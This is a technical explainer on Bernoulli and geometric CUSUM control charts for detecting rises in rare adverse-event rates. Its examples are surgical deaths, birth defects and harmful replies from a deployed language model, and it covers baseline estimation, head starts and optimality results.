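# Bernoulli and Poisson CUSUM charts for monitoring rare adverse event rates

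## What these charts do and when they are needed

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart keeps a running score to detect a lasting rise in the rate of an unwanted event. A Bernoulli CUSUM updates the score after each yes/no outcome, known as a Bernoulli trial, such as whether an operation ends in death, a newborn has a particular malformation, or a factory part fails inspection. A Poisson CUSUM instead uses counts per period, such as the number of malformations registered in a month. It is named after the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count when events happen independently at a steady average rate.

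Each observed item is a trial, and a trial with the bad outcome is an event. The baseline rate, p0, is the probability of an event per trial when nothing has gone wrong. The elevated rate, p1, is the higher probability that the chart's designer wants to detect quickly. A process is "in control" while it runs at its baseline rate and "out of control" once that rate has changed. Being in control means only that the rate is constant, so a process can be in control and still perform badly. Benneyan (2001), in *Design, Use, and Performance of Statistical Control Charts for Clinical Process Improvement*, gives the example of a hospital where half of all medications consistently lead to an adverse event.

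Harmful outputs of a deployed language model pose the same problem. Each reply is either harmful or not under some fixed definition, and harmful replies may occur only a few times in 100,000. A new model version or a new group of users could raise the rate, and the rise would be hard to see in any one day's traffic. Suppose the baseline is 10 harmful replies per 100,000 and may double to 20.

### False alarms and detection delay

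Rare events cluster by chance. In the language-model example, a stretch of 10,000 replies contains one event on average. A rule that raised an alarm at three or more events per stretch would go off in about 8% of stretches at the unchanged rate and catch only 32% of stretches after the rate doubled. Raising the threshold to five would cut false alarms to about 0.37% of stretches, but the rule would then catch only 5% of stretches at the doubled rate.

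Woodall, in *The Use of Control Charts in Health-Care and Public-Health Surveillance*, points out that a scheme that tests repeatedly will eventually raise a false alarm with probability one, and will also eventually detect any lasting rise. A chart must therefore be judged by its waiting times, usually by the mean wait, called the average run length (ARL). The wait for a false alarm should be long, and the wait between a real rise and its alarm, called the detection delay, should be short. A stricter alarm rule lengthens both waits, so the conflict between avoiding false alarms and detecting rises quickly remains however long monitoring continues.

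The acceptable time between false alarms depends on the consequences of an alarm. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, note that monitoring has no convention like the 5% level for significance tests, because the acceptable rate of false alarms varies so much between applications. For deaths after heart surgery at one British centre, they chose limits that gave each of their two charts a false alarm about once in 9,600 patients, or roughly once in nine years.

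### Why three-sigma limits fail at low rates

The ordinary tool for watching a proportion is older than the CUSUM. Walter Shewhart introduced his control charts in 1924, and the version for proportions, the p-chart, remains common in hospitals. The user groups trials into batches, often a month's worth, plots the proportion of events in each batch, and draws limits three standard deviations ("three sigma") above and below the baseline. With n trials in a batch, the upper limit is

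p0 + 3 × √(p0(1 − p0)/n).

Benneyan explains that when measurements follow a normal curve, 99.73% of points fall within the limits while the process is unchanged. Another 0.135% fall above the upper limit, which is one false alarm in about 740 points. This rate does not hold for batches with very few events, because their counts do not follow a normal curve.

At the baseline of 10 events per 100,000 replies, a batch of 1,000 replies averages 0.1 events, and nine batches in ten are empty. The upper limit is 0.1 + 3 × 0.316, or 1.05 events, so a batch needs two events to cross it. This happens by chance about once in 214 batches, over three times as often as the normal curve implies. Yet if every batch held exactly one event, the rate would be ten times the baseline and no point would cross the limit. With batches of 500, the limit drops to 0.72 events, so any batch with an event crosses it,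 and about one batch in 20 sets off a false alarm. The batch size below which a single event crosses the limit is about 917 replies, a threshold with no operational meaning.

| Trials per batch | Average events at baseline | Upper limit, in events | Events needed to cross | Average trials to a false alarm | Average trials to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 1 | 10,000 | 5,300 |
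| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1.05 | 2 | 214,000 | 57,000 |
| 20,000 | 2 | 6.24 | 7 | 4.4 million | 181,000 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 19.49 | 20 | 29 million | 189,000 |

These figures are calculated from the Poisson distribution, and the last column assumes that the rise begins with a new batch. The wait for a false alarm is twenty times as long in the second row as in the first, although both use the "three sigma" rule. This difference is an unintended result of the batch size. The p-chart works much better with batches of 100,000 and can't fairly be called invalid there, but even a tenfold jump in harmful outputs would go unreported until the batch was complete.

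Many users add "runs rules", which signal on patterns inside the limits, such as two out of three points beyond two sigma. These rules do not solve the problem with small batches. With 1,000 trials per batch, the two-sigma line lies at 0.73 events, so the rule signals whenever two of three consecutive batches contain an event. At the baseline rate, this happens by chance about once in 68 batches.

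Real data show the same problems at rates far above 10 per 100,000. The textbook chapter *SPC Charts for Rare Events* works through 2,193 births with 16 cases of oxygen deprivation, a rate of 0.7%. When the cases are counted by fortnight, more than half the points are zero, so the median is zero and the usual test for runs above or below it no longer works. The lower limit of the p-chart is also zero, so no single point can signal an improvement. Pooling the births by month or quarter would reduce the zeros but slow the detection of any change. *A Review and perspective on surveillance of Bernoulli processes* (2011) states that standard Shewhart charts for proportions are "no longer useful" where the event probability is very small.

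Benneyan recommends plotting the number of trials or the time between one event and the next. This gap chart uses every event as it arrives, but it is better at detecting improvement than harm, because a rise in the event rate shortens the gaps and a gap cannot be shorter than zero. Neuburger, Walker and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of control charts for monitoring clinical performance using binary data*, found that the gap chart could not detect increases at all in their comparison, because its lower limit was at or near zero. Since one short gap is weak evidence of a rise and several in a row are much stronger evidence, a chart needs some way of adding them up.

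### Accumulating evidence and resetting at zero

A CUSUM chart keeps a running score. Every event raises the score by a fixed amount, every harmless trial lowers it by a very small fixed amount, and the chart signals when the score reaches a preset alarm limit. The two amounts come from the log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable an outcome is under the elevated rate than under the baseline. For a baseline rate of 10 per 100,000 and an elevated rate of 20 per 100,000, one event offsets about 6,900 harmless trials. The score therefore tends to fall at the baseline rate, where events average 10,000 trials apart, and to rise at the doubled rate, where they average 5,000 apart. Because the score carries over from month to month, two events 200 trials apart count the same whether they fall in one calendar month or two.

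The score cannot fall below zero. Without this floor, a long period with few events would build up a reserve that a later problem would first have to use up. After a million replies at the baseline rate, an unrestricted sum would be below zero, on average, by the amount that about 307,000 harmless replies subtract. If the rate then doubled, the sum would need nearly 800,000 further replies to return to zero. Woodall reports that the health-care literature calls this reserve "credit" and the industrial literature calls it "inertia", and he criticises older repeated tests that let it accumulate. With the floor, a long enough period without events brings the score to zero, where it stays until the next event. The user typically also resets the score to zero after an alarm.

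Neuburger and colleagues show the difference using one hospital's record of deaths within 90 days of major bowel-cancer surgery. The hospital did about 30 planned operations a month, and baseline mortality was 3%. The CUSUM signalled in month 9. The monthly p-chart did not cross its three-sigma limits in 16 months, but a run of eight points above the baseline gave a signal in month 13. This is weak evidence because it comes from one hospital. Their comparison of charts tuned to have similar false-alarm rates is more informative. With a baseline of 1% and a false alarm about every 14,400 patients, the p-chart took 1,000 patients on average to detect a rise to 2%, and the CUSUM took 750. For a rise to 3%, the p-chart took 600 and the CUSUM 320.

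When the event rate doubles, a chart that updates after every trial reduces the detection delay by a quarter, a moderate gain, because it does not have to wait for a batch to fill. The same reasoning applies to the language-model example, but the percentages do not carry over directly because the 1% baseline used here is a hundred times the rate in that example.

### From factory defects to surgical deaths

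The British statistician E. S. Page published the CUSUM in 1954 for industrial production. Earlier charts judged each new point alone or with a few of its neighbours, but Page's rule could use as much of the recent data as the evidence warranted. Ewan and Kemp discussed a version for Poisson counts in 1960, and Lucas studied it in detail in 1985.

In 1978 Chen proposed what became the Sets method for monitoring birth defects. It counts the births between successive malformations of a given type and signals when a chosen number of consecutive counts all fall below a threshold. The method is easy to use by hand, but it records only whether each count is below the threshold and ignores its exact size. For years, published comparisons mainly set it against the Poisson CUSUM. Users of that chart often grouped births into arbitrary periods, which also discarded information.

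In 1999 Reynolds and Stoumbos worked out the properties of the Bernoulli CUSUM, which scores each inspected item separately. They showed that it detects changes substantially faster than a p-chart on grouped items and also outperforms a CUSUM on the grouped data. In *A comparison of surveillance methods for small incidence rates*, Sego, Woodall and Reynolds (2008) applied the chart to birth-defect surveillance and found it better than the Sets method in nearly all the cases they examined.

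According to Steiner and colleagues, Williams and others proposed the CUSUM for surgical results in 1992, and de Leval and others first applied it in 1994, to heart operations on children. De Leval's group had reviewed a series of arterial switch operations on newborns in which too many patients died. According to *Cumulative risk adjusted mortality chart for detecting changes in death rate*, the group held that a CUSUM would have revealed the problem sooner. Steiner and colleagues added an adjustment for each patient's risk in 2000. In *Debate*, Woodall and Steiner later defended that version against simpler displays and warned that pooling a surgeon's results over time could delay the discovery of a decline.

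### The standard assumptions

The basic theory assumes that the trials are independent, that the baseline rate is constant, and that the rate rises suddenly and stays high. Frisen (2002), in *Statistical Surveillance. Optimality and Methods*, describes the usual form of the last assumption, in which the level jumps at an unknown time from one constant value to another. A chart's delay figures apply to that kind of change. The chart may still signal after a gradual rise or a burst that ends after a day, but the figures do not predict how long that will take.

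Events that arrive in clumps are not independent. One user who sends the same harmful request fifty times can produce fifty events with a single cause, and a chart that counts them as independent will signal almost at once. Statisticians call this overdispersion, meaning more variation than the model allows. Woodall warns that it can greatly increase false alarms and that the best remedy is not yet settled.

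Surgery violates the assumption of a constant baseline more clearly than any other. In the data of Steiner and colleagues, the estimated risk of death ranged from 2.5% for the healthiest patients to 86% for the sickest. Only 2.5% of trainee surgeons' patients died, compared with 6.6% for the centre as a whole, and an unadjusted CUSUM made the trainees look substantially better than the senior surgeons. This was because the trainees had the easy cases, and when an operation ran into serious trouble, a senior surgeon took over and the case was added to the senior's record.

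## Deciding what to count and estimating the baseline rate

The trainee surgeons looked good partly because of a rule about whose record an operation went on. Anyone who sets up a chart has to make such rules before calculating anything, and the baseline rate has meaning only under those rules. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, which deals with German hospitals, uses what it calls performance indicators, each of which specifies both which patients count and the baseline failure probability. If the hospital later widens the group of patients, it needs a new baseline.

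### Trials, events and their order

In the language-model example, a trial could be a reply, a conversation or one user's activity in a day. The choice matters most when events bunch together. If each conversation is a trial, fifty harmful replies to one user in a sitting count as one event instead of fifty. Even mild bunching can make false alarms much more frequent. *CUSUM design for detection of event-rate increases for a Poisson process* (Bourke, 2021) reports that a chart designed to run for 300 events between false alarms ran for only 98 when the gaps between events followed a Weibull distribution with shape parameter 0.8, which is somewhat more variable than the exponential distribution the chart assumes.

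The event needs a fixed, written definition. If reviewers start judging borderline replies more harshly in March, the chart may well signal in April even though the model has not changed. If an automatic detector judges the replies, the chart counts flagged replies, and its baseline is the rate of all flags, including mistaken ones.

Some users measure the gaps between events in days because nobody records the number of trials. SAS's *The RAREEVENTS Procedure*, a manual for charting software, allows this only if the opportunities for an event stay roughly constant. In its example of accidental needle sticks in a hospital, staff should be handling needles about equally often throughout. Traffic to a language model can double in a month, which would double the harmful replies per day even if the rate per reply stayed the same. Measuring gaps in replies instead of days avoids this problem.

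Trials should enter the chart in the order they happened, which is awkward when outcomes are delayed. Suppose the event is death within 30 days of surgery. A death on day 2 is known that day, but survival can't be confirmed until day 30. If the hospital enters deaths at once and survivors a month later, the chart receives only deaths for its first month and may signal even if the death rate is at baseline. It is safer to enter every patient 30 days after surgery, although this delays every alarm by 30 days. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes an R package with a follow-up setting for this purpose.

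Labeling can delay detection more than the chart does. In the language-model example, a CUSUM needs roughly 120,000 replies to detect a doubling of the event rate. A service that sends 100,000 replies a day reaches that number in a little over a day, so if human reviewers take a week to label them, labeling causes most of the delay.

### How many events the baseline needs

The natural estimate of the baseline is the number of events divided by the number of trials, taken from a period when nothing was wrong. When events are rare and independent, their count has a standard deviation of about its own square root. The relative standard error of the estimated rate is therefore

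1 / √(number of events).

The formula does not include the number of trials, so 100 events in a million replies and 100 deaths in 10,000 operations both let us estimate the rate to within about 10%.

| Events expected | Replies needed at 10 per 100,000 | Relative standard error | 95% interval if the count is as expected, per 100,000 | Chance of an estimate at least 20% too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
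| 10 | 100,000 | 32% | 4.8 to 18.4 | 33% |
| 25 | 250,000 | 20% | 6.5 to 14.8 | 19% |
| 100 | 1 million | 10% | 8.1 to 12.2 | 2% |
| 400 | 4 million | 5% | 9.0 to 11.0 | under 0.01% |

These figures come from the Poisson distribution. After ten events in 100,000 replies, the upper end of the interval is almost as high as the doubled rate that the chart is supposed to detect.

A sample may also contain no events. The estimated rate is then zero, which a CUSUM can't use because its scores depend on the ratio of the elevated rate to the baseline. The sample still gives an upper bound. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no events in n trials is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. So with 95% confidence the rate is below 3/n. After 30,000 replies without an event, the bound is 10 per 100,000. Bland's *Detecting a single event* uses exact binomial probabilities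 and a 2.5% tail, which raises the bound to about 3.7/n. Either bound is a poor substitute for a baseline, since the true rate could be a tenth as high.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *The Effect of Parameter Estimation on Upper-sided Bernoulli Cumulative Sum Charts*, recommend a Bayes estimator, which combines the sample with the user's prior belief. Suppose the user treats experience with similar systems as equivalent to seeing about 2 events in 20,000 replies. After 30,000 further replies without an event, the estimate is 2 in 50,000, or 4 per 100,000. The estimate can't be zero, but with so little data it depends heavily on the prior belief, so a careless guess will directly affect the chart.

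### What happens when the estimate is wrong

Most published designs treat the estimated baseline as if it were exact. Kim and Lee (2015), in *Adjustment of Control Limits for Geometric Charts*, calculated the effect at a true baseline of 1 in 10,000, the rate in the language-model example. For a gap chart designed to have an in-control ARL of 370 events, the actual ARL had a standard deviation of 154 events across baseline samples of 100,000 trials. With a million trials, the standard deviation was still 88. In a sample of 90,000 trials, nine events are expected. A user who saw 12 would get a false alarm every 124 events on average, and a user who saw 15 would get one every 51.

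Lee and colleagues compared the CUSUM with this type of gap chart and found the CUSUM even more sensitive to error in the baseline. That is plausible, because the error puts a small bias into every step of the score and the CUSUM adds up the steps. They conclude that an accurate baseline needs a very large sample, which is often unrealistic. *Exponential CUSUM Charts with Estimated Control Limits* (2014) similarly reports that a CUSUM on the times between events needs a "quite large" baseline sample, and that estimation error harms both the false-alarm rate and the speed of detection.

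Underestimating the baseline makes false alarms much more frequent. In Bourke's version of the chart, each event raises the score by a constant k and lowers it by the length of the gap just ended, and the chart signals when the score exceeds h. To detect a doubling of the rate with 1,000 events between false alarms, Bourke recommends k = 0.721 and h = 5.499, both in units of the average baseline gap. If the true baseline is 10 per 100,000 replies, that gap is 10,000 replies. A user who underestimates the baseline by 20%, at 8 per 100,000, takes the gap to be 12,500 replies and makes both constants 25% too large. On the true scale, they are k = 0.901 and h = 6.874. A direct calculation for these values gives about 120 events between false alarms, in line with the 100 and 150 that Bourke's tables give for two similar charts.

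| Estimated baseline, per 100,000 | Average events between false alarms | Average replies between false alarms | Average replies to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 120 | 1.2 million | 90,000 |
| 10 (correct) | 1,000 | 10 million | 120,000 |
| 12 | 7,400 | 74 million | 190,000 |

The false-alarm columns assume that the score starts at half the alarm limit, as in Bourke, and the last column assumes that the score is at zero when the true rate rises from 10 to 20. Underestimating the baseline rate by 20% makes false alarms about eight times as frequent, and the chart detects a doubling only 30,000 replies sooner. Overestimating it by 20% makes false alarms much rarer, but the chart needs over 50% more replies to detect a doubling.

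Estimation error does more damage when the target ARL is longer. The same 20% underestimate shortens a target ARL of 100 events to about 31, a factor of three, compared with a factor of eight for the longer target. *Reduction of the Effect of Estimation Error on In-control Performance* (2017), which studies risk-adjusted charts, also lists the desired ARL among the things that determine how much estimation error matters, along with baseline sample size and the event rate. Operators of large systems want long intervals between false alarms, so they need better baseline estimates than a small clinic does.

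A larger underestimate makes the chart unusable. With log-likelihood scores for detecting a doubling, each event cancels the fall in the score over about 0.69 of the estimated average gap between events. If the estimated rate is 31% too low, that stretch is 10,000 replies, the true average gap, so the score no longer tends to fall at the baseline rate. If the estimate is any lower, the score tends to rise until the chart signals, and this happens repeatedly. A baseline sample expected to contain ten events has a 13% chance of giving an estimate that low.

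### Raising the alarm limit to allow for the error

One correction sets the alarm limit so that the ARL is right on average over all the baseline samples a user might have drawn, although each user's chart depends on only one. Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, argue that this is the wrong target. A few samples give very long run lengths and pull up the average, so the correction can leave more users with short run lengths than before. Kim and Lee's adjustment has a related weakness. With 100,000 baseline trials, it raised the average ARL from 326 to 368, almost exactly on target, but also raised its standard deviation from 154 to 169.

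Gandy and Kvaløy instead guarantee the desired ARL with a stated probability, such as 90%. They use the bootstrap, which treats the estimated process as the truth and simulates the estimation over and over. For a baseline of 100 events in a million replies, the user would

1. simulate many samples of a million replies at exactly 10 per 100,000, and re-estimate the baseline from each;
2. find the alarm limit that each re-estimate suggests, and the limit that a chart built on it would really need at 10 per 100,000;
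3. add to the original limit a margin large enough to cover the shortfall in 90% of the samples.

In their main illustration, a CUSUM for normally distributed measurements with a target run length of 100 observations, estimation error had a substantial effect even with 1,000 past observations. The adjustment removed most of the short run lengths, and they describe the resulting delay in detection as modest. The delay looks larger for rare events. With a baseline estimated from 100 events and Bourke's k, a 90% guarantee of 1,000 events between false alarms raises the limit by about 36%, and detecting a doubling of the rate then takes about 165,000 replies instead of 120,000. With a baseline of only ten events, the adjustment helps little, because the margin has to cover possible baseline rates at which the score climbs even when the rate has not changed.

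When the baseline sample would be impractically large, Lee and colleagues suggest monitoring a continuous quantity instead. A severity score for every reply, for example, provides some information even when no reply is severe enough to count as harmful. But ordinary replies may drift in severity without any change in the rare harmful ones, or the reverse.

### Charts that need no baseline

Some methods don't need a baseline rate set in advance. Bell, Gordon and Pollak proposed one for yes/no data in 1994, in *An efficient nonparametric detection scheme and its application to surveillance*. Ross, Tasoulis and Adams proposed another in 2012, in *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown*. After each new trial, their method splits the record at every possible point and uses Fisher's exact test to compare the proportion of events before and after each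 split. The test takes the total number of events as given and calculates how likely a difference at least that large would be by chance, so the unknown baseline drops out of the calculation. The method then smooths the strength of evidence for a change across neighbouring split points and signals if the largest smoothed value exceeds a threshold. The position of that value also gives an estimate of when the rate changed.

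The thresholds come from a million simulated sequences with an event probability of 50%, the case most prone to false alarms. At any other baseline, the method produces false alarms less often than intended. With a target of 500 trials between false alarms, the actual number was about 510 at a baseline of 20% and about 1,000 at a baseline of 1%.

Ross and colleagues compared their test with a Bernoulli CUSUM that was given the exact rates before and after the change. When the rate rose from 10% to 20% after 300 trials, their test took an average of 56 more trials to detect the change, and the CUSUM took 44. When the rate rose after only 50 trials, their test took 163 and the CUSUM again took 44. At a rate of 10%, 50 trials contain about five events and 300 contain about 30. If the number of events is what matters, the equivalent baselines at a rate of 10 per 100,000 are 50,000 and 300,000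 replies.

They also ran a CUSUM with the wrong rates, and it did worse than their test in every case. It took 497 trials to detect the same rise from 10% to 20%. This CUSUM was designed to detect a rise from 20% to 30%, an error they call small. The process had moved to the chart's baseline rate, so we would expect a delay close to the interval between false alarms. We can learn little from this comparison about a baseline that is off by 10% or 20% of its true value.

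The published thresholds are not suitable for very rare events. Ross and colleagues measured detection delays only for baseline rates between 10% and 40%, and the longest false-alarm interval in their tables is 5,000 trials, half the average gap between events in the language-model example. The method would still work for such rare events, but the user would have to simulate new thresholds for far longer sequences.

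A chart that estimates its baseline from the data it monitors also cannot detect a rate that was already too high on the first day, because there is no change to find. Adjusting the threshold does not fix this.

### A measured rate or a tolerable one

The same limitation applies to a baseline measured from past data. The worked example in *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* takes its target from patients treated in the first year of the study. A chart set up this way detects departures from that year's results, whether they were good or bad. In Benneyan's hospital, where half of all medications led to harm, it would not signal as long as that rate continued.

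The alternative is to set p0 at the highest rate the organisation will tolerate. This needs no baseline sample and avoids estimation error, because the organisation chooses the number, but it can make the chart slower to detect an increase. Suppose the true rate is 10 per 100,000, the tolerable maximum is 15, and the user builds the chart to detect a doubling of that maximum, to 30. False alarms become extremely rare. But if the true rate doubles from 10 to 20, the score still tends to fall, because 20 is closer to 15 than to 30 on the chart's scale. With Bourke's constants, an alarm would take about 500,000 replies, four times as long as with the correct measured baseline.

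The choice between the measured rate and the tolerable rate as a baseline depends on what the alarm is for. A team that wants to know whether last week's software update did harm needs the measured rate, and a regulator who enforces a ceiling needs the tolerable one. Where both questions matter, it is reasonable to run two charts on the same data and limit their combined false alarm rate. A new model version has no history from which to measure a rate, so its operator must forecast one from tests before release.

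## Building a Bernoulli CUSUM chart

The user chooses a baseline rate p0 and an elevated rate p1, and these two rates determine everything about the chart except its alarm limit.

### From one trial to a running score

Let x be 1 if a trial is an event and 0 if it is harmless. The score of a trial is its log-likelihood ratio, the natural logarithm of its probability at the elevated rate divided by its probability at the baseline:

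- event: ln(p1/p0)
- harmless trial: ln((1 − p1)/(1 − p0))

With p0 = 0.0001 and p1 = 0.0002, the score is ln 2, or 0.6931, for an event and −0.000100015 for a harmless reply. The probabilities of independent trials multiply, so their logarithms add, and the total score over any stretch of trials measures how strongly the outcomes favour the elevated rate.

The difficulty is that nobody knows where the stretch should begin. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* sets the problem out as a test of whether the failure rate changed from some unknown patient onward. One could total the scores from every possible starting point up to the latest trial and keep the largest total. Page's recursion gets the same answer while storing a single number:

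L = max(0, L + score of the new trial),

where the L on the right is the value before the trial. If the old total is positive, it pays to extend the old stretch. If it is zero, the stretch may as well start afresh. So the floor at zero does more than stop a reserve from building up. It makes the score equal to the strongest evidence for a rise that began at any earlier trial, and a score of zero means that no starting point favours a rise.

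### Rescaling the score

Multiplying both scores and the alarm limit by the same constant leaves every alarm where it was, so the user can choose convenient units. Define

r1 = ln((1 − p0)/(1 − p1)),

r2 = ln(p1(1 − p0)/(p0(1 − p1))).

Here r1 is the amount that a harmless trial subtracts, and r2 is the difference between the score of an event and the score of a harmless trial. The score of any trial is then r2·x − r1. Dividing by r2 gives the usual form of the Bernoulli CUSUM:

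S = max(0, S + x − r1/r2).

Every trial now subtracts r1/r2, and an event also adds 1. In the running example, r1 is 0.000100015 and r2 is 0.693247, so r1/r2 is 0.000144. This is an event rate of 14.4 per 100,000, between the baseline of 10 and the doubled rate of 20. If events occurred at exactly this rate, the additions and subtractions would balance on average.

The reciprocal, r2/r1, is about 6,931 trials. Users normally round it to a whole number, m, so that each trial subtracts exactly 1/m.

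### Updating only at events

A harmless trial can only lower the score, so it can never set off an alarm. Nothing is lost by waiting for the next event and doing all the subtractions at once. If the score is in units of trials, each event adds m and each trial subtracts 1. Counting the gap as the number of trials up to and including the next event, the update becomes

C = max(0, C + k − gap),

with k equal to m. This is the geometric CUSUM, so called because the gaps between events in independent trials follow a geometric distribution. Bourke proposed it in 1991, eight years before Reynolds and Stoumbos published the trial-by-trial form. The reference value k is a break-even gap: an event that arrives sooner than k trials after the last one raises the score, and an event that arrives later lowers it, unless it is already at zero.

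The two forms apply the floor at different moments. The Bernoulli score can reach zero partway through a gap, and the event at the end of the gap then raises it to m − 1 in units of trials. The geometric form applies the floor after counting the event, so the same event leaves its score at zero. The two recursions imply that, just after any event, the Bernoulli score in units of trials exceeds the geometric score by exactly m − 1.

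The conditions for equivalence follow from that offset. Chang and Gan proved them in 2001 for whole-number constants, and Saccucci, Lucas and colleagues, in *A Closer Look at the Equivalence of Bernoulli and Geometric CUSUM Control*, restate them. The charts signal at the same trial, whatever the data, if all of the following hold:

| | Bernoulli CUSUM | Geometric CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| Reference value | 1/m | m |
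| Alarm limit | h | m·h − m + 1 |
| Starting score | (w + m − 1)/m | w |

The starting values in the last row caused years of confusion. A geometric chart that starts at zero matches a Bernoulli chart that starts at (m − 1)/m, as though an event had just happened. Despite their own proof, Chang and Gan compared the two charts with both starting at zero, and concluded in 2007 that the geometric chart was more sensitive. In one of their cases, the rate rose from a baseline of 30 events per 100,000 to 180. With about 30,000 trials between false alarms for each chart, the geometric chart took 1,018 trials to detect the rise and the Bernoulli chart took 1,514.

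Szarka and Woodall explained in 2012 that the discrepancy arises because the geometric chart has a built-in head start. Saccucci and colleagues confirmed this by exact calculation. The matching Bernoulli chart takes 1,018 trials to signal, the same as the geometric chart, when it gets the same head start, and 1,574 when it starts at a true zero. The 556-trial gap is the average wait for one event at the elevated rate, because a score of zero stays at zero until the first event. Chang and Gan had also reported an advantage when the charts had been running for a long time, but Saccucci and colleagues attribute it to a faulty simulation. They calculated exact delays of 1,439 and 1,434 trials for those two charts.

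Users can therefore choose whichever form is more convenient. The geometric form suits rare events and hand calculation because, at 10 events per 100,000 replies, it needs an update only once every 10,000 replies on average. Saccucci and colleagues consider the Bernoulli form simpler when a computer already records every trial or the user also wants to detect a fall in the rate.

### The running example, event by event

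For a doubling in the event rate from 10 to 20 per 100,000, the likelihood formula gives k = 6,931. The chart in this example uses Bourke's slightly larger value, k = 7,210, with an alarm limit of h = 54,989, which he tuned for a chart that has been running for a long time. The score falls by an average of 2,790 per event at the baseline rate until it reaches the floor, and rises by an average of 2,210 per event at the doubled rate.

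Suppose the next ten harmful replies arrive after gaps of 12,000, 1,500, 900, 2,000, 400, 1,100, 700, 600, 300 and 500 replies. The table shows how the score changes when it starts at zero and when it starts at 27,495, half the alarm limit.

| Event | Gap | k − gap | Score, starting at 0 | Score, starting at 27,495 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 | −4,790 | 0 | 22,705 |
| 2 | 1,500 | 5,710 | 5,710 | 28,415 |
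| 3 | 900 | 6,310 | 12,020 | 34,725 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 5,210 | 17,230 | 39,935 |
| 5 | 400 | 6,810 | 24,040 | 46,745 |
| 6 | 1,100 | 6,110 | 30,150 | 52,855 |
| 7 | 700 | 6,510 | 36,660 | 59,365 (alarm) |
| 8 | 600 | 6,610 | 43,270 | |
| 9 | 300 | 6,910 | 50,180 | |
| 10 | 500 | 6,710 | 56,890 (alarm) | |

The score starts at zero and cannot go below it, so it stays at zero after the first gap, which would otherwise lower it to −4,790. Every later gap is shorter than 7,210 and raises the score, which passes the limit of 54,989 at the tenth event. The equivalent Bernoulli chart subtracts 1/7,210 per reply and has a limit of 8.627. Its score at the tenth event is 8.890, so it signals on the same reply.

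These gaps are much shorter than a doubling of the rate would produce. The last nine events fall within 8,000 replies, a rate of about 112 per 100,000, or eleven times the baseline. After a doubling, some gaps would still exceed 7,210 replies and lower the score, so the score would take about 24 events on average to climb from zero to the limit.

Each harmful reply can add at most 7,209 to the score. After a long quiet stretch, the first leaves the score at zero and it takes at least eight more to reach the limit, so even back-to-back harmful replies cannot set off an alarm before the ninth. This gives some protection against alarms caused by a user who triggers two or three harmful replies in a row.

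### Head starts

The event rate may already be too high when a new chart starts, or still be too high when a chart restarts after an alarm and a failed repair. In 1982 Lucas and Crosier proposed giving the score a head start by setting its initial value above zero, usually at half the alarm limit. If the rate is already high, the score then has only half as far to rise before an alarm. If the process is in control, the score soon drifts down to zero and the head start has no further effect. In the table above, the head start brings the alarm forward from the tenth event to the seventh.

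For the running example, a direct calculation with exponentially distributed gaps gives the average costs and benefits:

| Starting score | Average replies to a false alarm | Average replies to detect a doubling present from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7 million | 121,000 |
| 27,495 (half the limit) | 10.0 million | 68,000 |
| 41,242 (three quarters) | 8.2 million | 37,000 |

Starting the chart at half the limit shortens the average time to a false alarm by about 6% and the detection delay by 44%. The extra false alarms come early. An in-control chart has roughly a 7% chance of signalling before the head start wears off, so an alarm in the first weeks deserves a little more suspicion than a later one. Starting at three quarters of the limit makes early false alarms much more common.

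Saccucci and colleagues found a similar trade-off for a chart with a 1% baseline, designed to detect a rise to 2.5%. Starting at half the limit cut the delay from 527 trials to 335, and shortened the interval between false alarms from 29,249 trials to 27,880. When the rise came long after the start, the average delay was 488 trials if the chart returned to zero after each false alarm, and 487 if it returned to half the limit. A head start therefore has almost no effect on how quickly a chart detects later problems, and a comparison in which only one chart has a head start is misleading. They report that the chemical company DuPont ran more than 100,000 CUSUMs a day with head starts, almost always at half the limit.

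Starting at half the limit means a different starting point in the geometric and Bernoulli forms of the chart. In the running example, half the geometric limit corresponds to a Bernoulli score of 4.81, but half the Bernoulli limit is 4.31. Anyone who converts a published design should convert its starting score too.

### What Moustakides proved

Textbooks and papers often describe the CUSUM as optimal. The claim rests on a theorem by Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, which made exact a result that had previously held only in the limit of ever rarer false alarms. The theorem uses a measure of delay that Gary Lorden introduced in 1971. Let τ be the last trial at the baseline rate and T the trial at which a rule signals. Lorden's delay is

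sup over τ of ess sup E[(T − τ)⁺ | the first τ outcomes].

The expectation is the average number of trials from the change to the alarm, given all outcomes before the change, with the delay counted as zero if the alarm came first. "Ess sup" takes the worst history that has a positive probability, and "sup" takes the worst moment for the change. For a Bernoulli CUSUM, the worst history leaves the score at zero just as the rate rises.

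Moustakides proved that, for independent observations with known distributions before and after the change, no rule with an in-control average run length of at least γ trials has a smaller Lorden delay than the likelihood-ratio CUSUM whose in-control average is exactly γ. The theorem covers every rule that uses the same outcomes, however complicated, and it holds whether false alarms are frequent or rare.

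Lorden's measure is less informative about typical delays. In *Sequential Change Detection Revisited*, Moustakides (2008) contrasts it with two others. Moshe Pollak's measure still takes the worst moment for the change, but averages over the histories in which no alarm has yet occurred. Albert Shiryaev's treats the moment of change as random, with a known distribution, and averages over both the moment and the histories. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure is the rule established as optimal for Pollak's measure, in the limit of rare false alarms. It adds up the likelihood ratios from all possible starting points, whereas the CUSUM keeps only the largest. Pollak and Tartakovsky later proved that the procedure also minimises the average delay when a change arrives after a long period of monitoring with repeated false alarms.

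Critics find Lorden's measure too pessimistic because a chart is seldom in its worst state when the change occurs. Moustakides replies that the other two measures assume that the time of the change is independent of the observed outcomes. That assumption can fail when a hospital relaxes its precautions after months without a death, or an operator loosens a model's safeguards after a quiet month. The score is likely to be at zero at such times. The argument is good for processes that people adjust in response to results, but weaker for faults that arise independently of the record.

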